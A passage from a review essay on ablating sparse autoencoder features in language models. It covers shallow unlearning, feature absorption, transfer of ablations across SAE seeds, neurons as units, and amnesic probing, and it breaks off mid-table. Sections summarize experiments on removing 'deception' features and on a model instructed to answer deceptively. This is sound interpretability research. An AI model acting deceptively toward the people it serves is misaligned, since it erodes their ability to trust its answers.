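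Suppressing a single feature can also have a large effect. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The intervention seems to have removed the model's tendency to write in French rather than its knowledge of French words and grammar, since losing that knowledge should have hurt comprehension as well.

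An experiment on a model from the same family makes it more plausible that such a small edit could have this effect. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took pairs of translation prompts with the same content, one that Gemma 3 4B handled well and one that it handled badly. They copied the activation at the last token of the good prompt into the run on the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good prompt asked for English, the output began to switch to English at layers 15 and 16. The switch worked equally well when the copied activation came from an unrelated sentence, or when they only added one fixed vector. The content of the sentence began to transfer at layer 17. This suggests that one direction in this model can push the output into English without carrying the content of the sentence.

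Their SAE results are less encouraging for ablation. No set of features reproduced the effect of that direction. The later distinction between closely related target languages had clear SAE features, but intervening at the last token did not change which language the model wrote. The French result therefore shows what one feature can do, but we shouldn't expect the same of every feature labeled with a language.

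### What it would take to remove a capability

Researchers often describe interventions like the French one as removing a capability. Removing French would mean that the model could not read, write or translate it, and that clever prompting could not restore the ability. Retraining the model in French should also be about as hard as training a model that never had the ability. SAE ablation doesn't change the weights, so the ability returns as soon as the researcher stops editing the activations.

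In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four small models facts about invented authors, then suppressed between 50 and 500 features that were more active on one author than on the others. They measured selectivity by dividing the rise in loss on that author by the rise in loss on the authors the model should remember. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to about 64,000, the selectivity score rose from 1.08 to 5.52 for GPT-2 Large but fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03, for GPT-2 Small.

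Hatua and colleagues connect the improvement to cleaner separation between features. However, as they describe the edit, the modified model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, while the baseline is the original model. Reconstruction error then raises the loss on both sets of authors and pulls the score towards 1, so a larger dictionary could score better partly because it reconstructs better. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had found zeroing features ineffective for unlearning, and made their activations negative instead. That edit also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so it is even harder to interpret as a removal.

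Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee deletion either. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that output tests can't distinguish deleted information from suppressed information, and proposes checking whether the internal representation can be restored. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that the internal representations left by many leading unlearning methods still separated the supposedly forgotten classes well. The methods had mostly broken the match between those representations and the final classifier, and simple fine-tuning could restore that match.

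In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tested whether a function returns under further training after its features are removed. The model was DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, and the function was "deception", defined as giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. Kapelko used SAEs on two MLP layers to find features that were more active on 1,000 false statements than on 1,000 true ones. Each cycle removed up to 50 of these features and then trained the model for up to five epochs on false statements alone. Over ten cycles, the deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered within a few epochs, often to above its starting level. Perplexity on ordinary text worsened from about 41.5 to 56.5.

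The experiment only weakly supports Kapelko's conclusion that deception is distributed through the model and regenerates when removed, at a cost to the model's general ability. The deception score divides a feature's maximum activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones, so it measures the features rather than what the model writes. Zeroing the highest-scoring features lowers the score almost by definition. Training on false statements would probably also teach a model to produce them whether or not the original mechanism survived.

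Most of the rise in perplexity came during the retraining phases, and narrow training on a thousand sentences can damage a small model even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control with random features. A run with the same retraining but no ablation would be at least as useful.

In an early attempt in the same project, Kapelko blocked the same features in every cycle. This failed, with perplexity reaching 120 after a single round of retraining. Retraining had probably changed the model's representations so much that the old dictionary no longer fitted them. If so, anyone who wants an ablation to survive further training would have to find the features again after each round.

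### A cause the model can do without

Some features affect exactly what their label predicts, but too weakly to change the answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for such features in GPT-2 small, using the two-name sentences from the self-repair experiments, where the answer is the name that appears only once. The SAE had 1,024 features and was trained on activations from 2,000 of these prompts, taken at the last token before layer 9. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one feature had an average activation of about 30 to 52 when that name was the answer and at most 7 when it was the repeated name.

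Munigety removed the ten most selective features one at a time. On prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by an average of 0.67. On other prompts it hardly moved. Removing the features cumulatively gave this:

| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4 |
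| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4 |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4 |

A logit difference of 3.71 means the model favours the right name over the wrong one by about 41 to 1. Removing the feature lowers the difference by 0.67, which reduces the odds to about 21 to 1. The feature is therefore a cause of the model's preference, and its effect is specific because the odds halved only for the feature's own name. But the feature isn't necessary for the right answer, since the model still strongly favours the right name without it. No backup mechanism is needed to explain this, because the support that remained was enough to produce the answer.

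The cumulative result, which Munigety takes as evidence of redundant pathways, is weaker evidence than it looks, although work on self-repair shows that GPT-2 small does have such pathways on this task. The top ten features belong to ten different names, so at most one of them was the feature for the right answer on any one prompt, and none was on prompts with the other six names. If removing each feature lowers the score by 0.67 on prompts with its own name and has no effect on the others, removing all ten should lower the average by 10/16 of 0.67, or 0.42. The observed fall was 0.39, so the effects are nearly additive, with no sign of pathways that compensate for one another or fail together. Testing whether the model can do without what the SAE has learned about "Mary" would require removing every feature that carries "Mary" from the same prompt.

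The most selective features weren't the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and removing it cost 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19 and cost 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features that could easily be chance, so it would be rash to conclude that selective features matter less, but there is certainly no support here for ranking features by selectivity and assuming that the top ones matter most. (The effects also roughly halved when Munigety reworded the sentences.)

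### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

When removing an SAE feature does little, the SAE may have divided the activation badly, or the model may not contain any small part whose removal would do more. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tried to separate these possibilities by building a second dictionary for the same name task, this time with knowledge of the answers. They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that holds, minus the average over all prompts. Each activation is then approximately

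a ≈ overall average + vector for the correct name + vector for the repeated name + vector for the order

This dictionary shows roughly the best an SAE could do. Makelov and colleagues used three tests to compare the two kinds of dictionary on the outputs and internal vectors of groups of attention heads known to matter for the task.

To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the logit difference, normally about 3.3, remained. To test necessity, they did the reverse. They deleted the reconstruction and kept only the overall average and the reconstruction error. If D is the logit difference after each edit, the necessity score is

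1 − |D(average + error) − D(average)| / |D(unedited) − D(average)|

Suppose replacing the activations with their average lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and adding back the error, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, raises it to 0.9. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8, because the error restores a fifth of the lost logit difference. The score measures whether the reconstruction as a whole is necessary, so it can be high even if no single feature is necessary.

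The test of control requires more precision. To change John into Mary, the researchers subtract the John vector and add the Mary vector, then check whether the model predicts the same next token as it does when they insert the real activation from a prompt about Mary. For an SAE, a search algorithm chooses which features to remove and add, typically one of each. The researchers also measure how much of the reconstruction the swap removes, because an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could pass the test by overwriting everything at once.

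Makelov and colleagues found that basic SAEs did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on prompts from the task, but poorly when trained on general web text. Even the task-trained version was much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly), came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on the task. An SAE whose decoder directions were left at their random starting values did much worse, which is good evidence that the learned directions matter.

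In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year. Swapping two features gave the same prediction as inserting the real activation 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent with no edit. A further test used a small model trained on children's stories, with SAEs trained on the model's general training text. Changing as many as eight features did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors.

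Two features can therefore carry most of an attribute, at least in an SAE fitted to a narrow task, as Munigety's also was. Most researchers use public SAEs trained on general text, where these results are weaker, so some of the small effects in other studies probably come from the SAE's dictionary rather than the model.

### Single features on a large scale

The broadest evidence on removing single features comes from Cho and colleagues, who studied features that respond to one word and its variants. There is little doubt about what these features detect or which output to measure. They zeroed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 stretches of web text and measured the change in the logit of its word. As a control, they removed a random feature with similar average activation. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more when they removed the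 word's feature than when they removed the random one.

Removing features has consistent but usually small effects. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces the odds of the word by a bit less than a quarter. The average effect was 0.52 for number features and 0.06 for ordinary noun features. Only 13 percent of the noun features changed their word's logit by more than 0.1 in either direction when removed.

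For the SAE family in which nearly every word stayed within twice its original rank, Cho and colleagues measured the rank at the edited layer, before any later layer could respond. Redundancy within the vector is therefore a more likely explanation than self-repair by later layers, since other features or the reconstruction error must already have promoted the same word.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, reports in passing that ablating one feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". The paper attributes this to behaviour being split across several features, and to the model getting the same information from other tokens. It uses steering instead, arguing that ablation understates a feature's role. That may be true, but it assumes the feature had a role, and ablation would also show no effect if the model didn't normally rely on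 the feature.

The evidence is stronger for sets of features than for single features. Joint removals have changed most of a model's answers on some tasks, and Tiwari and colleagues also needed a set to flip verdicts on true and false statements. Single removals have mostly just reduced the model's margin, though the French feature is an exception. The studies of sets and of single features used different models, tasks and measures, and removing a larger set usually means a larger edit, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast comes from the features themselves. Hoang and colleagues' matched controls rule out set size as the explanation for their own results, which support the claim that the nine Word Content features together contribute a lot to the task. The features probably contribute unequally, but no one will know how much each contributes until they are removed separately and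 in smaller groups.

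## Can a feature be correctly identified and still be an unreliable causal unit?

Ablating features one at a time only helps if the researcher has found the right feature for each concept. Researchers usually judge this by a feature's label or by how closely its decoder direction matches a direction known to carry the concept. A feature can do well on both measures and still be a poor choice for ablation. It may be inactive when the concept is present, it may cover only part of the concept, or a second SAE trained on the same activations may have no equivalent feature.

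### A model whose concepts are known

In a real language model nobody knows the true directions, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model in which they are known. The model takes a list x of 32 numbers, each standing for a concept and each zero 95 percent of the time. It squeezes them into a vector h with only 8 coordinates and then tries to rebuild them:

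h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that one concept adds to h. The model learned to represent 22 of the concepts and dropped the 10 that counted least in training. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on h and, for each of the 22 concepts, found the feature whose decoder direction was closest to the concept's direction. Bal measured closeness by absolute cosine similarity, where 1 means the two directions point the same way or exactly opposite ways.

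Bal audited a good TopK SAE, which kept 4 features active at a time, and a deliberately weak one, which kept 13. In each test, Bal presented one concept alone, zeroed the matched feature and measured how far the model's output for that concept fell. In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect, because the matched feature was not active on any of 500 inputs containing the concept.

That number sounds worse than it is. Bal's abstract describes these features as having passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one of the 17 did. The others were simply the nearest features available, and it's no surprise that removing a feature that points somewhere else has no effect. When Bal retrained both SAEs under stricter computational controls, 18 of the weak SAE's matches passed the standard and 3 of those were inert. (Earlier SAEs with the same settings had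 matched only about a tenth of the concepts, which is a very large change to put down to rounding, so I would not lean on any rate from the weak SAE.)

All 22 of the good SAE's matches passed, but 2 of them, with cosines above 0.999, were inert in both runs.

This happens because the cosine test uses only a feature's decoder direction, and whether the feature ever activates depends on its encoder weights.

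Both inert matches in the good SAE came from pairs of concepts that the toy model had placed in opposite directions, which is an efficient form of superposition when two concepts rarely occur together. Concepts 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. One SAE feature pointed along concept 1 and was active whenever concept 1 was present. When concept 8 was present, h pointed the other way, so the encoder's sum was negative and the feature's activation was zero. Ablating the feature therefore had a large and specific effect on concept 1 and none on concept 8. But steering with a negative multiple of the feature's direction did produce concept 8, raising its output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

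Some of this comes from the matching rule. If Bal had required the directions to have the same sign, the rule would have rejected this feature for concept 8 and might have found another of the 128 features that was active for that concept. Separately, the weak SAE had a feature with a reasonable direction that kept falling just outside the 13 largest activations. For one such feature, the outcome depended on which build of the software Bal ran.

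A toy model can show that these failures are possible and how they arise, but not how common they are in a language model, where many concepts are present at once. Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only 7 concepts matched a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and 1 of those 7 features was never active on its concept. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate. Still, researchers should check that a feature is active on the relevant prompts before they report a null result from ablating it, since the check takes very little compute.

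### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also be inactive on some of the inputs it seems to describe. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has unambiguous answers. They used Gemma-2-2B and the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and trained linear probes on the same activations to find the direction for each letter.

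One SAE had two features for the letter L, one active on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens beginning with a capital. This is called feature splitting, and it tends to increase with dictionary size. For example, a feature for mathematics in a small SAE may become separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Splitting is fairly harmless if the researcher knows about it and ablates the features together, but ablating only the capital-L feature would leave most words beginning with L unaffected.

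Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, at layer 3, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most words that do, but not on "short". A second feature, active on variants of "short", represented the first letter instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction to the residual stream.

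Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with ablations, measuring the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. For "short", ablating the word feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. The effect nearly vanished when they projected the probe's direction out of the word feature's decoder direction before ablating. The word feature therefore affected spelling mainly through its component along the "starts with S" direction.

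This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" correspond to perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and that the model's activation on the word "short" is p + c. Two separate features can reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ in a basic SAE. A single feature pointing along p + c can reconstruct it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, the single feature uses one of the k places instead of two. Since "short" always starts with S, merging the two directions doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

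Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four made-up concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first did not activate when the second was present, and the feature for the second included both concepts' directions.

Absorption makes single-feature ablations misleading in two ways. Zeroing the "starts with S" feature on "short" has no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Zeroing the "short" feature does have an effect, but it removes the first-letter information along with everything else the feature carries about the word, so the effect can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

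Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. This is discouraging because one might hope those changes would give cleaner units. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if all the main features for the letter are inactive and one other feature has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. It misses cases where several features together replace the main one, or where the main feature is active but weak. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and editing the original word has little effect.

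### Would another SAE give the same units?

If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE trained on the same layer should have a feature whose removal has the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which produce a vector for each image patch. Each setting had five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The study sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each with one feature in each of the other four, choosing pairs to maximize the overall agreement between decoder directions.

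For each pair, the study removed the first feature and recorded the change δ in the encoder's final output, then separately removed its partner and recorded the change δ′. The error was

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A second change in exactly the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
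|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

These settings differ in several respects, but one comparison mostly isolates dictionary size. In an earlier trial with DINOv2 at layer 11 and 6,144 features, 41 percent of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary to 3,072 features raised the share to 70 percent. A larger dictionary may offer more ways to divide up the same activations.

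Splitting, where one SAE uses several features and the other uses one, explains few of the failures. When the study let up to eight features of the second SAE stand in for the original, the number of passes hardly changed (1,795 instead of 1,790 in the best setting). Even a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features turned few of the failures into passes.

Similar directions were necessary for a pass but not sufficient, for the same reason as in Bal's toy model. What a feature adds to the activations also depends on where it is active and how strongly. Let c be the cosine between two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and r the ratio of their overall activation sizes. The mismatch between what the two features add at the edited layer is then

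1 + r² − 2rcρ

Two features with equal overall activation (r = 1) and nearly identical directions (c = 0.98) have a mismatch of 0.82, far above 0.25, if they are active on rather different patches (ρ = 0.6). The mismatch wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. So when a removal failed to carry over, it was nearly always because the two features added different vectors, rather than because later layers reacted differently to similar ones.

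#### Random dictionaries as a baseline

The same study trained SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random initial values and the encoder trained as usual. None of the 3,200 pairs of a trained feature and a feature from one of these SAEs passed in any setting. Random directions did not come close to reproducing a trained feature's effect, even though random structure may receive good automatic labels.

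The random-decoder baseline is limited for causal claims, however. The result shows that random features don't have the same effects as trained ones, but random features might still have consistent effects of their own. The random-decoder SAEs also had two to five times as many active features, so removing one of their features wasn't equivalent to removing a trained one. A more demanding test would be to label the features of a random-decoder SAE, ablate them, and check whether the damage is as specific as it is for trained features. Makelov and colleagues came closer to this when they compared trained SAEs with random directions on the two-name task, where the trained SAEs did clearly better. I think the two results together make it unlikely that just any dictionary would produce the effects of trained features.

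#### Different families of SAE

Researchers mostly use public SAEs, which come from different groups with different training methods, so changing only the random seed is a mild test. Cho and colleagues compared three such families in their study of features for single words. They measured how removing a feature affected the output, and also whether removing it at one layer detectably changed how strongly later layers' vectors favoured the word. It did so at 92 to 100 percent of the edited layers with GemmaScope and a set of BatchTopK SAEs (a variant that applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens), but at only 31 to 34 percent with LlamaScope. At the edited layer itself, the word stayed close to its old rank in 96 to 98 percent of cases with LlamaScope, compared with 62 to 71 percent for the other families on the Gemma-2 models.

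Cho and colleagues present this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but their evidence doesn't support that for LlamaScope. They tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other two families only on Gemma models and GPT-2, so the contrast could come from the SAEs, the language models or both.

Their comparisons within one model are more informative. In Gemma-3-1B, removing a word's feature had a significant effect on its logit at 18 of 25 layers with the BatchTopK SAEs but at only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope. Across 627 cases matched by word in two Gemma models, the BatchTopK features also had the larger effect on later layers. The type of activation function doesn't seem to explain this, since in a small controlled comparison the difference went the other way, with JumpReLU features mattering slightly more than TopK ones. That leaves the training data, the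 size of the dictionary and the rest of the training method. Whatever the reason, "the feature for this word is causally important at this layer" is partly a statement about the SAE. (SAEs trained on different kinds of text are a further source of variation.)

### A feature that marks failure without causing it

The feature a researcher chooses can depend on the prompts as well as the SAE. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts from the two-name task and looked for features that were more active when the model chose the wrong name. The top feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was 56 times as active on failures as on successes.

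The word "keys" explained the failures. It was the object that one person gave the other in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed on 42 of those. With the other seven objects, it failed 7.5 percent of the time. The feature was active on "keys" and almost nowhere else in the prompts. It represented the wrong sense of the word but detected the token very well.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature at every token of the 45 prompts, and accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, a difference of one prompt. If the feature's cryptographic meaning were interfering with the task, removing it should have raised accuracy.

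They then repeated the analysis with four new random samples of prompts, keeping the same SAE. The model failed on "the keys" at least 75 percent of the time in every sample, but the original feature came top only in the first. Three other features took its place. The top three features had been nearly tied in the original sample, with effect sizes (the difference in average activation divided by its spread) of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89. Probably several features carry information about "keys", and small differences between samples determine which one ranks first.

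The ablation may therefore have failed for several reasons. The feature may accompany the disruption without causing it, or it may be one of several features that together disrupt the task. The damage may also have happened before the edit at layer 8. The paper acknowledges all of these possibilities. Removing the whole group of near-tied features would be a sensible next experiment.

### Choosing features by what they do to the output

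One reply to such results is that researchers chose the wrong features. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguished features that track patterns in a model's input from features that affect its output, and proposed an output score to identify the second kind. On this view, if editing an accurately labeled feature has no effect on the output, it is an input feature, and researchers should not have expected it to control the output.

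This distinction matters for AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in the same year. In AxBench, a model is given ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. Another language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, which means a method scores nothing for steering so strongly that the text becomes incoherent. SAE features did badly and scored below simple baselines.

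Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the poor result came largely from how Wu and colleagues chose and labelled the features. They made three changes:

- They labelled features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag, and seldom in others.
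- They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches.
- They tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original benchmark had used one value for all.

On Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but worse than asking the model to mention the concept. One hundred randomly chosen features, with their public labels, scored about as low as in the original benchmark.

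Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the improvement doesn't come from better features. Short tags like "baseball" are probably easier to work into a response. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that on the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompting mostly closed, which easier labels wouldn't explain. I find this fairly persuasive, though part of the gain could still come from the separate tuning.

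When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and selected features only by the text on which they were active, steering got only slightly worse. With good enough labels, then, features chosen for tracking an input mostly shaped the output too. This complicates the reply from Arad and colleagues, because the split between input and output features may partly reflect poor labels.

None of this rescues ablation, since a direction can steer very well even when removing the feature does nothing, as with Bal's opposite pairs.

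### Neurons as rival units

A more radical reply is to give up learned dictionaries and go back to neurons, the hidden units of the MLP blocks. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can be ablated by the same subtraction as a feature. Unlike a learned feature, a neuron is part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no second dictionary that might divide the model up differently.

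Researchers had abandoned neurons because most seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and because circuits made of neurons were far larger than circuits made of features, as in the comparison by Marks and colleagues. In 2026 several groups challenged both reasons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits described with MLP neurons are as sparse as those described with SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, respond to unrelated things. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, nearly all the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

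The main ablation evidence comes from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. On every pass they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that the model's performance at any one token depends mostly on a small minority of strong activations. The result supports neurons as a sparse description, but the test removed a very large group of activations at once. It doesn't show that any single strong neuron has a specific effect, and a small rise in average loss could hide a large decline in some rare skill.

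Tigges and colleagues also tested single units more directly. They ablated a neuron, then put back activations that a language model had predicted from only the neuron's written description. At high activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The test is well designed because a description that is accurate about the wrong things would not restore the model's behaviour. I would like to see the same test on SAE features.

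The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token when allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. A researcher who wants to account for a single prediction therefore has many more neurons to examine in the largest model.

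Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Even a neuron that looks muddled from its inputs can have a simpler effect on the output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

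Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of them represented something related to the fact. Using neurons removes the doubt about whether another dictionary would have given different units, but one unit still rarely carries enough of a behaviour for its removal to change the answer.

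## Are the features a probe reads the ones that drive behaviour?

When no single unit carries enough of a behaviour, researchers must choose a group of units to remove. A linear probe can help them choose, because its weights identify a direction along which activations differ when a concept is present, but the model may not use that direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which predates SAEs, proposed testing this by removing everything a probe can find and checking whether the model gets worse at its ordinary task.

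### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues trained probes for six grammatical properties on BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. Removing the directions one probe uses rarely removes the property, because a new probe can detect it along other directions. They therefore trained a probe, projected its directions out of the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than a percentage point. As a control, they projected out the same number of random directions.

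| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
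| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 percent because this version of the test let it see the word it had to predict. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, which is closer to how it was trained, removing the phrase markers lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT made some use of the phrase information in this version of the test.

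Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing a property. But six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the properties are hard to compare when the number of directions removed varies so widely. BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind.

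Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on three of the properties with more precise edits. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation of words with that label and the average of the rest. For syntactic dependency, this took 41 directions, compared with 779 when they reran the original method. A probe trained after mean projection was right only 14 percent of the time. BERT's word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 79.5 percent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a label, lowered accuracy to 86.8 percent.

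BERT does use syntactic dependency, but removing that information lowers accuracy by only about 7 to 15 points. Most of the 87-point drop in the original experiment probably came from damage to other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the probe's directions for two of the three properties.

Removal can also be incomplete. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested edits to BERT on sentences where the model had to make a verb agree with its subject. It used separately trained probes to measure how completely each edit changed the target property and how well it preserved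 another property. Each method did better on one measure at the expense of the other. Methods that erased a property were far less reliable than methods that swapped its value, for example from singular to plural. Ablating an SAE feature is also an erasure, but the study didn't test it.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Amnesic probing removes everything a probe finds as a unit. Tiwari and colleagues instead split a probe's direction into SAE features to see whether the features that contribute to the probe's readout are the ones that affect the model's answer.

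They took the task from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is told to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, then judges whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" are true. Long and colleagues found that the model still answered correctly for 16 percent of simple affirmative statements and 44 percent of negated ones.

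To build the probe, Tiwari and colleagues regressed the layer 20 activations on whether the statement was true and whether it was negated, and kept the direction w associated with truth. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it scored a random true statement above a random false one 98 percent of the time (0.5 is chance). It decodes whether the statement is true, which under this instruction is not the same as what the model will answer.

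Because the SAE writes the activation as a sum, the readout is a sum too:

w·h = Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + w·(h − ĥ)

The last term is the reconstruction error's contribution to the readout. If it is small, then w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) plus a constant, and each feature contributes its activation f_i times its alignment with the probe, w·d_i.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of their alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by gradient, meaning how much a small change in f_i would change logit(True) − logit(False). The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, far more than the 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance. But the 16 features most aligned with the probe still left out 14 of the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive.

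They then compared sets of 16 features by ablating them. They took one set from the top of each ranking and another from features that ranked high in both, which required going past the top 100 of each list. They chose a further set by training a mask that gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted sum of the contributions f_i (w·d_i) matched the readout with as little total weight as possible. Training the mask uses the features' activations but no information about the model's answers.

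| Features ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Change in probe readout (%) |
|---|---|---|
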